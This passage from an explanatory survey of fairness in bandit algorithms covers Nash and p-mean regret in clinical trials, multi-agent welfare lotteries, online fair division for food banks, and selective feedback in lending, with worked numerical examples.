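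Their example against UCB has two drugs. One always works, and the other has a mean of (2e)^(−T), where T is the number of patients, so it practically never works. With 1,000 patients, UCB gives the useless drug to at least seven. Because the outcomes are almost certain in advance, these patients have the same places in the queue in practically every run, and each has an expected reward below e^(−1000). The product of all 1,000 expected rewards is therefore at most e^(−7000), which makes their geometric mean at most about 0.001. The Nash regret is at least 0.999, although about 99 per cent of the patients recover.

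If the trial could instead assign those few useless doses by lottery across the whole queue, every patient would have an ex-ante reward of about 0.99 and the Nash regret would be about 0.01, even though just as many patients would get the useless drug. Nash regret penalises an algorithm for concentrating the risk of a useless dose on patients who can be identified in advance, and a lottery removes most of that penalty.

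Barman and colleagues' algorithm therefore opens with a lottery:

1. For the first 16√(kT ln T / ln k) rounds, pick one of the k arms at random. Each patient's ex-ante reward is then at least 1/k of the best arm's mean.
2. From then on, choose the arm with the highest *Nash confidence bound*, which is its average so far plus 4√(average × ln T / n), where n is the number of tries.

The margin in step 2 shrinks when an arm's average is low, so the second phase almost never returns to a very poor arm. The algorithm's Nash regret is of order √(k/T), ignoring logarithms. No algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case, because Nash regret is never smaller than average regret, which has a worst-case lower bound of the same order.

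### Extending the guarantee to every p

Krishna, John and colleagues (2024), in *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits*, replaced the special bound with ordinary UCB after the lottery phase and covered all values of p up to 1. To rule out the example above, they assume a minimum mean for every arm. Because this minimum shrinks as T grows, they describe the assumption as little more than requiring positive means. But with three arms, the minimum exceeds 1, the largest reward their model allows, until the run has more than five billion rounds.

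*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) removes that assumption. Its algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, repeatedly runs through all the arms, in a fresh random order each time. This lottery phase ends when some arm has a lower confidence bound above zero and has been tried more than 192p²σ² ln T / (lower bound)² times, where σ measures the noise in the rewards and p counts as 1 if it is above −1. By then every arm's margin of error is small compared with the best mean, so ordinary UCB can take over without risking a nearly worthless arm.

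For p from 0 to 1, the algorithm's regret is of order σ√(k/T), up to logarithmic factors. For p below −1, it is of order σ|p|k^((|p|+1)/2)/√T, and for p between −1 and 0, it is of the same order without the factor |p|. In simulations with 50 arms, regret fell faster than under either earlier algorithm and was higher for lower values of p.

For p below −1, the bound drops below 1 only after about p² × k^(|p|+1) rounds. With ten arms (k = 10) and p = −10, that is ten trillion rounds, not the ten million implied by the paper's remark.

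Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, extend the approach to infinite sets of arms whose mean reward is a linear function of d features. Picking uniformly at random makes little sense there, so their opening phase tosses a coin for each patient to choose between the most informative arms and a lottery over at most d + 1 arms. The lottery's expected reward is at least 1/(d + 1) of the best arm's. Nash regret is of order d/√T, ignoring logarithms, compared with d^(5/4)/√T in the previous bound. For negative p, the regret bound is larger by a factor of d^(|p|/2).

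### A needle in a haystack

For negative p it remained unclear how much of the dependence on k came from the problem and how much from the lottery. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, published in July, answer this up to logarithms. Write q for −p. Their proof considers k possible trials. In each, a different drug has mean μ and all the others have mean 0. A patient's ex-ante reward is therefore μ times the probability s that the algorithm picks the useful drug. The argument has four steps:

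1. Without data, s is 1/k on average over the k trials. To raise it, the algorithm needs a minimum amount of information about which drug is useful.
2. One round adds at most s × μ²/2σ² units of information. An algorithm that rarely picks the useful drug therefore learns slowly as well.
3. Lifting s clearly above 1/k takes on the order of σ²/μ² rounds. In each of these, the term m_t^(−q) in the p-mean is about k^q times as large as it would be for a patient who is sure to get the useful drug.
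4. If μ is about σ√(k^q/T), those rounds make up a fraction of about 1/k^q of the trial, which is just enough to lower the p-mean by a fixed fraction of μ.

Every algorithm has regret of at least order σk^(q/2)/√T on some problem. For q below 1, the ordinary lower bound of σ√(k/T) is larger and still applies.

A uniform lottery does worse than this because s stays at 1/k until the algorithm has tested all the drugs, which takes about k times as long as step 3. Testing the drugs one after another is better because, after r thorough tests, the algorithm has found the useful drug with probability r/k and can already give it to some patients. The penalty per round has then fallen from k^q to (k/r)^q. These penalties sum over r to order k^q when q is above 1, which matches the lower bound.

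### Pairing each risk with a safe choice

Sarkar and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called UCB-HARE:

1. Put the arms in a random order.
2. Treat the patients in pairs. For each pair, toss a coin to decide who gets the *scheduled* arm and who gets the *anchor*.
3. To find the scheduled arm, count 1, 2, 3 and so on, and list the divisors of each number up to k. Each divisor is a position in the random order. With three arms the schedule begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, so the arm in position r gets a share proportional to 1/r.
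4. The anchor is the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, provided that bound is above zero. If no arm qualifies yet, both patients get the scheduled arm.
5. Once there is an anchor with lower bound B and every arm has at least 32σ² ln(8kT/δ) / B² tries, where δ is the permitted chance of error, switch to ordinary UCB.

The anchor can be any arm that the data have shown to have some value, even if it isn't the best. A coin flip decides which patient in a pair gets the risky arm and which gets the safe one, so their order in the pair doesn't matter. Once the algorithm has thoroughly tested r of the k arms, every later patient has an ex-ante reward of at least r/(4k) times the best arm's mean.

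The regret matches the lower bound up to logarithms for every fixed q, and the algorithm does not need q as an input. For ten arms, the table shows roughly how many rounds must pass before each bound falls below the best possible reward, ignoring logarithms and constants, including those that depend on p.

| p | Explore-then-UCB (Krishna and colleagues) | Welfarist-UCB | UCB-HARE and the lower bound |
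|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
| −2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| −5 | 10 billion | 1 million | 100,000 |

For q of 1 or more, UCB-HARE's bound requires k times fewer rounds than Welfarist-UCB's. The required number of rounds still grows exponentially with q, and the lower bound proves that no algorithm can avoid this.

### Simulations

Sarkar and colleagues compared the three algorithms over a million rounds on simulated problems with 50 arms, drawing the arms' means at random between 10 and 1,000. UCB-HARE's regret fell the fastest of the three at p = −0.5, −2 and −20.

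Another simulation, with 200 arms, shows why. Five arms had means of 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, and the rest had means of 10. Under Welfarist-UCB, the expected reward stayed at about 25 for the whole lottery phase and then jumped. Under UCB-HARE, it rose in steps, each time the algorithm found a better anchor. This was a single run, and the timing of the steps depends on the random order of the arms.

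A third test compared 10 arms with 100. At p = −1 the two algorithms performed similarly, although their proven bounds differ by a factor of √k. At p = −5 UCB-HARE clearly performed better. At p = −10 and −20 both algorithms' regret barely fell, because one bad round determines the result at these values.

These problems are easier than a drug trial in one respect. The noise had a standard deviation of 20 in the first simulation and 1 in the third, so one or two tries are nearly enough to tell whether an arm is good. In a trial where patients either recover or don't, the noise is about as large as the differences between drugs. None of the tests used medical data.

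### Where zero lies

All these algorithms require every arm to have a nonnegative mean, because the geometric mean isn't meaningful for negative numbers. Sarkar and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that treatments are screened before a trial, so none is harmful on average, though an individual patient may still suffer side effects. But some trials are run to find out whether a treatment is harmful, and the measure can't be used for those.

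The choice of zero on the reward scale matters even when every mean is positive, as it does for shares based on merit. If the trial in the first table recorded 2 for a recovery and 1 for no recovery, every ex-ante reward would rise by 1. Nash regret would fall from 0.247 to 0.099 and the regret at p = −1 from 0.637 to 0.128, while average regret would stay at 0.078.

### A trial happens only once

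The ex-ante reward averages over all possible runs. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that a trial is one irreversible sequence of treatments, so its fairness should depend on what happens in that sequence. Ghosh takes the geometric mean of the chosen arms' means within each run, then averages over runs. In the trial with 900 early patients, this lowers the geometric mean from 0.777 to 0.771, because a third of those patients actually get the worst drug.

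The difference is drastic if some arm has a mean of zero, because a single patient who gets that arm reduces the whole run's geometric mean to zero, however many others recover. Ghosh proves that this regret is at least the best mean times the probability that the algorithm ever tries such an arm. He must therefore assume that every mean lies above some positive floor, which the algorithm need not know. Under that assumption, an algorithm that tests the arms in strict rotation and then uses Nash confidence bounds has, with high probability, single-run regret of order √(k/T), up to logarithmic factors.

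Barman and colleagues had considered Ghosh's measure but preferred their own ex-ante measure because it assesses each patient's prospects separately. Both positions are coherent. Under the ex-ante measure, a lottery protects patients by giving them equal prospects, while under Ghosh's measure it does not protect anyone who draws the worthless drug.

UCB-HARE's random order gives the first patient an ex-ante reward of 0.6 in the three-drug trial, but the algorithm draws that order only once. If the worst drug comes first, the first four patients all get it. If the best drug comes second and results match the true rates, the algorithm has no anchor until about patient 64, and by then more than half of the patients so far have received the worst drug.

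### How long a trial has to be

The guarantees hold for long runs, and the constants in the proofs are large. The table shows how many patients each opening phase would need for the three drugs if the results matched the true recovery rates.

| Algorithm | Trial of 10,000 | Trial of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash confidence bound (Barman and colleagues) | 8,000 | 98,000 |
| Welfarist-UCB, p of −1 or more | 3,000 | 4,500 |
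| Welfarist-UCB, p = −2 | all | 15,100 |
| UCB-HARE, any negative p | 2,500 to 3,600 | 3,500 to 5,100 |
| Strict rotation (Ghosh) | all | 196,000 |

Ghosh's rotation ends only when one drug has produced about 34,800 recoveries, which is impossible with 10,000 patients. Regret fell in his simulations, which ran for at most 10,000 rounds, so he must have used smaller constants there than in the proof.

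UCB-HARE's opening phase treats patients better than the others do, because about half of them get the anchor. But it must try every drug often enough to satisfy step 5. In a trial of 10,000, at least 320 or so patients would get the drug that cures only 30 per cent, and nearly 1,000 would if the random order put that drug first. For an efficient unconstrained algorithm, the leading terms came to 16 patients. Smaller constants would narrow the gap, but the proof would no longer apply. The heavy exploration guards against a case in which only one drug works, but it harms more people than it protects when several drugs are reasonably good.

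### Is an early patient protected?

The p-mean regret can be low even when early patients did badly. The 900 patients who get a drug at random have an ex-ante reward of 0.6. Regret at p = −1 is 0.026 if 8,100 more patients follow and get the best drug, and 0.0003 if 899,100 do. That is almost a hundredfold improvement, but the first 900 patients do no better. For any finite p, gains to later patients can still offset losses to earlier ones, though a lower p requires larger gains. At p = −∞ they cannot, but then regret need not approach zero, because nothing is known about the drugs when the first patient arrives.

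Medical ethicists have debated the same problem in trials that shift patients towards the treatment that seems to work better. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, argues that such trials fail both early and late patients. Those who enrol early gain almost nothing from the adaptation because there is little data to adapt to, while some who enrol late still get a treatment despite strong evidence that it is worse. An adaptive trial may also need more participants than a non-adaptive one to reach the same statistical certainty, so the number who get the inferior treatment can rise even as their proportion falls.

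One reply is that medical progress always leaves later patients better off. Sim answers that nature decides when people fall ill, whereas a trial's allocation is a human decision and needs a justification. Patients could choose to enrol later, but somebody has to go first, and the sickest cannot wait. Sim concludes that the case for adaptation rests on total benefit, though its advocates often present it as concern for the individual. The same objection applies to the p-mean, because it also combines benefit across patients, though more cautiously.

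*Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* points to a stricter standard based on clinical equipoise, the principle that experts must be genuinely uncertain which treatment is best. This principle implies that patients should receive competent care and that taking part should not systematically disadvantage them. The ex-ante floors above are much weaker. With three drugs and a best mean of 0.8, the lottery's floor is 0.27, and UCB-HARE's proven floor for the first patient is 0.07.

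A guarantee can instead compare what each patient can expect with what they would have received anyway. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) requires that each person's expected reward, given all that the system knows at that moment, be at least that of a default option. In the paper's example, the rewards of three options are whole numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 30, 0 to 20 and 0 to 10. Once someone has observed an option's reward, it stays the same for everyone who gets that option later. The first person gets the first option, which has the highest average reward.

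Suppose the first option's reward turns out to be 8. The system may then offer the second option, which has an average reward of 10. It may offer the third, which has an average of 5, only in a lottery that picks the second at least 60 per cent of the time, so that the expected reward stays at 8 or more. The system may not offer an earlier person an expected reward below 8, even if doing so would help later people.

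The guarantee requires a known default and known reward distributions, and it can prevent all further learning. If the first option yields more than 10, which happens about 65 per cent of the time, the system may never try either of the others, even though the second could be worth 20.

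## Several people sharing one decision or one stream of goods

In a drug trial each choice affects one patient, but a single choice can also affect several people who disagree about it. Suppose two managers, Ruth and Omar, share a temporary analyst, and each week their firm hires one from either of two agencies, North or South. Ruth's ratings average 0.4 for analysts from North and 1 for those from South, while Omar's average 1 for North and 0.6 for South. An algorithm that maximizes their total rating would learn to hire from South every week, and Omar would never get an analyst from the agency he prefers.

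### Maximising the product of rewards

Hossain, Micha and Shah (2021), in *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, look for the policy that maximises the agents' Nash welfare, the product of their expected rewards. If p_a is the probability of choosing arm a and μ_{j,a} is its mean reward for agent j, the objective is

NSW(p) = Π_j (Σ_a p_a × μ_{j,a})

In the paper's example, four of ten agents get a reward of 1 from the first arm and nothing from the second, while the other six get the opposite. Always picking the second arm maximizes total reward but leaves four agents with nothing. If the algorithm picks the first arm with probability p, the product of the agents' expected rewards is p⁴(1 − p)⁶. This product is zero if the algorithm always picks the same arm and highest at p = 0.4, so the best policy by this measure picks each arm with probability equal to the share of agents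 who prefer it.

The lottery is fair only in expectation, since at least four of the ten agents get nothing in a given round, whichever arm is drawn. The same agents return every round, so their actual rewards approach their expected rewards over time. This averaging doesn't help a patient in a trial, who has only one turn.

For Ruth and Omar, four rules give four different answers.

| Rule | Weeks from North | Ruth's average | Omar's average | Total | Product |
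|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.600 |
| Highest product (Nash welfare) | 8% | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 0.602 |
| Best result for the worse-off | 40% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.52 | 0.578 |
| Each manager decides half the weeks | 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.560 |

The Nash lottery barely differs from the one with the highest total here, because Omar is fairly happy with South. Hossain and colleagues point out that the Nash lottery always lies in the *core*, a form of stability in which no group of agents could do better for its members if it controlled only its proportional share of the rounds. Omar alone could claim half the weeks, and hiring from North in all of them would be worth 0.5 to him, less than the 0.63 he already gets.

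*Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* instead maximises the total subject to a floor for each agent. This requires someone to choose the floor. A floor of 0.7 would move a quarter of the weeks to North and leave a total of 1.55.

### Learning the lottery

The simplest algorithm of Hossain and colleagues tries every arm a fixed number of times and then commits to the lottery that looks best. Its regret, measured in Nash welfare against the best lottery, grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds. Their version of UCB reduces this to √T by adding a bonus to each lottery's estimated Nash welfare, with each arm's uncertainty weighted by its probability in the lottery. However, the bonus removes the property that makes Nash welfare easy to maximise, and they know of no efficient way to find the lottery with the highest total.

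*An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen, 2022) solves this by moving the bonus inside the product. The algorithm adds the margin of error to each agent's estimated reward, caps the result at 1, and maximises the ordinary product, which standard software can do. With N agents, K arms and T rounds, regret is at most of order √(NKT) + NK. For ten agents, ten arms and 10,000 rounds, this lowers the bound from about 10,000 to 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

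These bounds look better than they are, because a product of many numbers below 1 is tiny. In the ten-agent example the best lottery has a product of 0.0012, so no algorithm could have a regret above 12 over 10,000 rounds. The bound of Jones and colleagues is about 470, and it rules nothing out until roughly 14 million rounds. Their proof uses the same effect. If 56 agents each expect at most half the maximum reward, the product is below a trillionth, and the proof can ignore the round.

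*No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) therefore replaces the product with its N-th root, the geometric mean. The best lottery stays the same, but halving everyone's reward now halves the welfare instead of dividing it by 2^N. Regret then grows like T^((N−1)/N), which is T^(2/3) for three agents and T^0.9 for ten, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on the exponent. Despite this faster growth, the new bound becomes informative after about 3,400 rounds in the ten-agent example, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

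The slow rate comes from agents who get almost nothing. Suppose nine of ten agents always receive 1, whichever of ten arms the algorithm picks. The tenth agent gets nothing from nine of the arms and receives 1 with probability 1/1,000 from the last. Over 10,000 rounds, a uniform lottery gives this agent about one success, too few to identify the useful arm. Always playing that arm would give the agent about ten. Under the geometric mean, the nine missing successes add up to a regret of about 1,030, when the best possible total is 5,010. As with the p-mean over patients, small differences near zero dominate the measure.

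### When averages are not enough

Zhang and colleagues also consider rewards that may change arbitrarily, with welfare calculated from each round's rewards rather than from long-run means. Under bandit feedback, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T in this setting. Their proof uses two arms and two agents, one who always gets 1 and one whose rewards follow one of two patterns.

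| | Neither arm pays | Only arm 1 pays | Only arm 2 pays | Both pay | Best chance for arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Pattern 2 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

In both patterns, arm 1 gives a reward 40 per cent of the time and arm 2 does so 50 per cent of the time. The patterns differ only in how often the two arms give rewards together, which an algorithm that observes one arm per round can never detect. Any lottery loses at least 0.002 per round under at least one of the patterns. If the algorithm observes every arm's reward after each round, regret is again of order √(KT ln T), regardless of the number of agents.

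Two extensions keep the Nash objective but change what the algorithm observes. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), each reward has several components, and each agent weighs them by their own fixed preferences. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers algorithms that learn only from comparisons between arms, and its regret bound grows as T^(2/3).

### Testing arms before assigning them

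A dispatcher who sends taxi drivers to pickup zones could first check live demand in a few zones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, study this kind of *probing*. Here the agents do not share one arm. Each driver gets at most one zone, and each zone takes at most one driver. In every round the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick a set of zones to probe, adding one at a time whichever promises the largest gain.
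2. Observe this round's reward in those zones for every driver.
3. Choose the assignment lottery that maximises Nash welfare, using the observed rewards for probed zones and upper confidence bounds for the rest.

Probing takes time, so each probe reduces the round's welfare by a fraction. The regret bound has the same order as that of Jones and colleagues, so any advantage is in the constant. The bound is hard to reconcile with step 1, because regret is measured against the full optimum and step 1 is guaranteed to reach about 39 per cent of the best achievable value, or less.

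The experiments used simulated rewards and New York taxi data from 2016, with closer pickups earning more. In one test, regret after 3,000 rounds was 65 per cent lower than under the algorithm of Jones and colleagues, which cannot probe. The drivers' positions were random and never changed, so demand did not shift as it would in a real city. With 12 drivers and eight zones, at least four drivers get nothing in every round, and the lottery can only spread that risk among the drivers.

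### An equal say

All these objectives measure a policy by what the agents receive. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) objects that people also care about how a decision is made. It cites a woman who left traffic court angry because the judge had dismissed her ticket without hearing her argument.

Their definition gives each of N agents 1/N of the probability, all of which must go to that agent's favourite arm. (An agent with several equally good favourites may divide it among them.) A policy is *procedurally fair* if its probabilities are the sum of these contributions. For Ruth and Omar, the procedurally fair policy is the 50–50 lottery. A policy's score is the largest share of its probability that can be attributed to the agents in this way. The Nash lottery scores 0.58 because it uses all of Ruth's half but hires from North, Omar's favourite,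 in only a twelfth of the weeks.

Caiata and colleagues compared policies on 7,776 simulated problems with two to ten agents and two to ten arms, varying how much the agents disagreed. They also built one problem from real rankings of four options by sampling 50 of 800 voters and assigning rewards of 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1 to each voter's first to fourth choices. The table gives each policy's score for equal say and its total reward as a share of the maximum.

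| What the policy maximises | Equal say, simulated | Total reward, simulated | Equal say, voters | Total reward, voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Total reward | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Nash welfare | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Reward of the worst-off agent | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Equality of rewards | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

In the simulations, outcome-based policies lost between a sixth and a third of the equal-say score, and the loss grew with disagreement among agents for all but the equality rule. Equal say reduced the total by 3 per cent in the simulations and 10 per cent among the voters. Caiata and colleagues conclude that it strikes the best balance, partly because it also does well on a third score, which measures equality. This score subtracts the average squared difference between agents' rewards, so a gap of 0.3 between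 every pair lowers it by at most 0.09. Every policy in the simulations scored at least 0.97 on it, including the one that ignored equality.

Equal say can waste a lot of reward. In an example from Caiata and colleagues, the first agent gets 1 from arm 1 and 0.99 from arm 2, and the second gets 0 and 1. Maximizing Nash welfare means always picking arm 2. Equal say means tossing a coin, which halves the second agent's expected reward to raise the first's by 0.005. They accept this, arguing that a good second choice does not replace influence over the decision. But the first agent might gladly give way, and the definition doesn't allow it. The algorithm also infers favourites from rewards instead of asking the agents, so it is unclear whether it would have satisfied the woman in traffic court.

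To learn the policy, their algorithm keeps a list for each agent of the arms that could still be that agent's favourite, and it picks an arm at random in a shrinking fraction of rounds. The proof works by counting the rounds in which any list is wrong. With the settings they used for the 50 voters, the proof guarantees correct lists only after several million rounds, but their only test run lasted 100,000 rounds.

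### Giving away goods one at a time

A food bank that receives truckloads of perishable food must send each one to a pantry at once, without knowing what will arrive next. Only the pantry that gets the food benefits, and only its verdict comes back. In *Honor Among Bandits* by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024), each good has one of m types, drawn at random, and each of n players has an unknown average value for each type. An arm is the act of giving a certain type to a certain player. The policy sets every player's chance of getting each type, and two constraints limit it in every round:

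- *Proportionality in expectation*: before the next good's type is known, each player expects at least 1/n of the value of getting everything.
- *Envy-freeness in expectation*: no player would expect more from another player's chances than from their own.

Envy-freeness implies proportionality, and with two players they are the same. Suppose two food pantries, East and West, share deliveries of fresh food and tins, which are equally common. East values them at 0.6 and 0.4, and West at 0.8 and 0.2. Sending all fresh food to West and all tins to East gives the highest total, 1.2 for one delivery of each, but East gets only 0.4, less than half of its total value of 1. The fair policy with the highest total also sends East a sixth of the fresh food. East then gets exactly 0.5, West gets 0.67, and the total falls to 1.17.

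This policy would break the rules that protect arms. East always gets the tins, which it values at 0.4, but only a sixth of the fresh food, which it values at 0.6. The policy therefore gives the worse of these two arms the higher probability, which meritocratic fairness forbids. It also never gives West any tins, which a minimum-share rule would forbid.

Learning is difficult because the best fair policy gives East only the minimum the constraint requires. If East actually valued fresh food at 0.62 and tins at 0.38, the same policy would give it a value of 0.48 and break the constraint. The algorithm of Procaccia and colleagues therefore starts with a uniform lottery, which is fair whatever the values are. It then uses its estimates to find a policy that satisfies the constraints with high probability without losing much value, and follows that policy from then on. Choosing the length of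 the opening phase involves the same trade-off as in calibrated fairness, so regret against the best fair policy is again of order T^(2/3). Without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve a lower order of regret, and if values can be arbitrarily close to zero, even T^(2/3) may be impossible.

### Why envy-freeness costs more

Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning*, assume that each player's values add up to 1, as in the example. Regret under proportionality then falls to order √T, but under envy-freeness it stays at T^(2/3). Their algorithm has four steps:

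1. Use the uniform lottery for the first √T × (ln T)² goods.
2. Find the policy with the highest optimistic total that is proportional for every set of values the data still allow.
3. For each player and type, find the policy that gives that player the most of that type, while staying proportional and losing little of the total from step 2.
4. Average the policies from step 3, allocate the next good accordingly, and return to step 2.

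Ordinary UCB would stop at step 2, but the constraints can stop that policy from trying combinations it still needs to learn about. Step 3 forces it to try them all. Schiffer and Zhang state that this works because proportionality has properties that envy-freeness lacks. One difference is that each player's proportionality constraint depends only on that player's own chances, so moving some fresh food from West to East can violate only West's constraint. With envy-freeness, the move may also make a third pantry envy East. Ten players have ten proportionality constraints but 90 envy constraints.

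The faster rate matters only in very long runs. Procaccia and colleagues mention a set of real food-allocation data in which 277 organisations received 1,760 donations in five months. For a run of that length, step 1 would last about 2,340 donations, so the food bank would hand out everything by uniform lottery. The regret bound also contains the factor n⁵m³, and computing step 3 takes time exponential in n and m.

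### Without knowledge of the future

Both constraints concern expectations, so the players' final shares can be less even. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when values are random but unknown at the time of allocation, no algorithm can reliably keep the final envy below order √T. Policies that are envy-free in expectation come within a logarithmic factor of that limit. The paper cites earlier work showing that if the food bank sees everyone's values before each decision, envy can vanish when arrivals are random. If an adversary picks the values, the limit is again √T, even when the bank sees them.

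The bank can always achieve proportionality in expectation against an adversary, but if it knows nothing about the future, it can do so only with a uniform lottery. Suppose the stream may end after any delivery and every player puts some value on every good. Each of the n players must then have at least a 1/n chance of getting the first good, and since the chances add up to 1, each must be exactly 1/n. No player has a surplus to offset a smaller chance at the second good, so the same argument applies to every later delivery. The bank must draw lots even though it can see who values each good most. If a different player cares about each good and the others barely do, the lottery achieves only about 1/n of the maximum total value.

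The bank can again do better than drawing lots if it has some knowledge of the future. With random arrivals from a known distribution, it can offset a pantry's small chance of fresh food with a large chance of tins within the same round. Knowing each pantry's total value can also be enough. If fresh food arrives first and the bank knows that both pantries' totals are 1, it can work out that the remaining food is worth 0.4 to East. It can then give East a one-in-six chance of the fresh food and promise it everything after that, which recovers the total of 1.17, compared with 1.0 from drawing lots.

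## Unequal uncertainty and outcomes that are never seen

A fair policy for a food bank sends something to every pantry, so the food bank eventually gets feedback from all of them. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, and it often starts with far more data on some groups than on others. The missing outcomes and the unequal data both matter when it chooses between two applicants who look equally likely to repay.

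Suppose a bank earns $40 on a repaid loan and loses $60 on a default, so it breaks even on people who repay 60 per cent of the time. Clara and Dan apply for the last loan available. The bank has made 1,000 loans to people like Clara and 20 to people like Dan, and 65 per cent of each group repaid. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of repaying is 62 to 68 per cent for Clara and 44 to 86 per cent for Dan.

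| Rule | What it compares | Who gets the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | the lower ends, 0.62 and 0.44 | Clara |
| Optimistic (UCB) | the upper ends, 0.68 and 0.86 | Dan |
| Meritocratic | whether the intervals overlap | either, by coin toss |

A risk-averse lender would use the cautious rule. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) object in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that this rule penalises Dan for the bank's ignorance, which may result from past exclusion. They suggest giving Dan a chance of the loan equal to the probability that he is the better risk, much as Thompson sampling would. If Clara's estimate were 0.68 instead of 0.65, that probability would still be about 39 per cent.

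The rules also differ in what the bank learns. Suppose it could lend to everybody whose interval has a lower end above 0.60. Dan would still be refused, because people like him would need about 350 loans at the same repayment rate to pass. The cautious bank never makes them a twenty-first loan, so their interval stays wide. Under the optimistic rule, the interval narrows with each loan, and the advantage Dan gets from its width disappears.

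### Why refusals hide mistakes

Under selective feedback, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its records soon show the defaults if it lends to a group that rarely repays, but they don't show the mistake if it refuses a group that would have repaid.

Groups with little data are more likely to be denied loans by chance. Suppose two groups both have a true repayment rate of 65 per cent, and a bank stops lending to any group whose recorded rate is below 60 per cent. The recorded rate will fall below 60 per cent about 24 per cent of the time for a group with 20 loans, but less than 0.1 per cent of the time for a group with 1,000.

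*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that better use of the same records cannot reliably solve the problem. Suppose the bank has always refused everyone from one district, although some people there are good risks. One new rule would go on refusing the whole district, and another would lend to its good applicants. The two rules differ only on people who never got a loan, so they earn the same profit on the records, and a learner that maximises recorded profit could choose either. Adding a penalty for unequal treatment of groups does not help if the learner calculates it from the same records. The learner may still choose the better rule, for example if what holds in other districts also holds in this one, but nothing in the data guarantees that.

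Kilbertus and colleagues therefore recommend policies that give every type of applicant some chance of approval. Their *semi-logistic* policies approve everyone whom the current model expects to be profitable and approve the others at random with some probability. The bank can then correct its records by weighting. If it approves 5 per cent of a certain type of applicant, it counts each of those borrowers twenty times, to represent the nineteen it refused for each one it approved. The correction works for any probability above zero, but a very small probability makes the estimate noisy.

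Such exploration can be cheap. Suppose the bank expects half of 1,000 applicants to repay, which would lose it an average of $10 per loan. Lending to 50 of them, or 5 per cent, has an expected loss of $500. If 70 per cent would in fact repay, the bank would earn an average of $10 per loan, and it gives up $10,000 by refusing them all.

### Equal error rates from the first round

Exploration can be unfair, because the bank must decide whom to take a chance on before it knows which policies treat groups equally. In *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019) require fairness in every round, including the exploratory ones. Their main example is the false-positive rate, here the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. The rates in two groups may differ by at most a set tolerance, and this guarantee applies to the true rates,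 which the bank does not know.

The algorithm relies on the fact that a bank that accepts everyone has a false-positive rate of 100 per cent in both groups, so it is fair whatever the true rates are:

1. Accept every applicant in an opening phase and record who repays.
2. Use these records to find the policies whose false-positive rates look nearly equal. Mixtures of two classifiers are enough.
3. Run a contextual bandit algorithm that chooses only among these policies.

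The length of the opening phase determines the trade-off between regret and fairness. Regret here is the number of extra wrong decisions compared with the best policy that meets the tolerance exactly. The table shows this trade-off for a million applicants, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Opening phase | Regret | Gap allowed beyond the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 percentage points |
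| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 point |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 points |

Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off. They construct two almost identical worlds and two classifiers that are accurate in both worlds, but each classifier is fair in only one of them. Telling apart worlds that differ by γ takes about 1/γ² observations. Until then, a fair algorithm must mostly accept everyone or refuse everyone, and it makes many mistakes either way.

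This is far milder than the exponential regret that Joseph and colleagues' rule can cause, because a constraint on group averages lets the bank treat individuals within a group differently. The proof also assumes that applicants are independent draws from one distribution. When an adversary chooses the order, as in the work of Blum and colleagues, equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups can be impossible.

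The proof also assumes that people who would default make up a fixed share of the population in each group. That share may be small, and its effect is hidden in the proof's constants. If a group makes up 5 per cent of applicants and a fifth of its members default, an opening phase of 1,000 applicants will include about ten defaulters from that group. An error rate estimated from ten people can be off by 30 percentage points, ten times the gap in the first row. The opening phase is also hard to justify outside lending. In the paper's example of prisoners awaiting release, it would mean releasing everyone for a while to see who reoffends.

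### Learning about small groups

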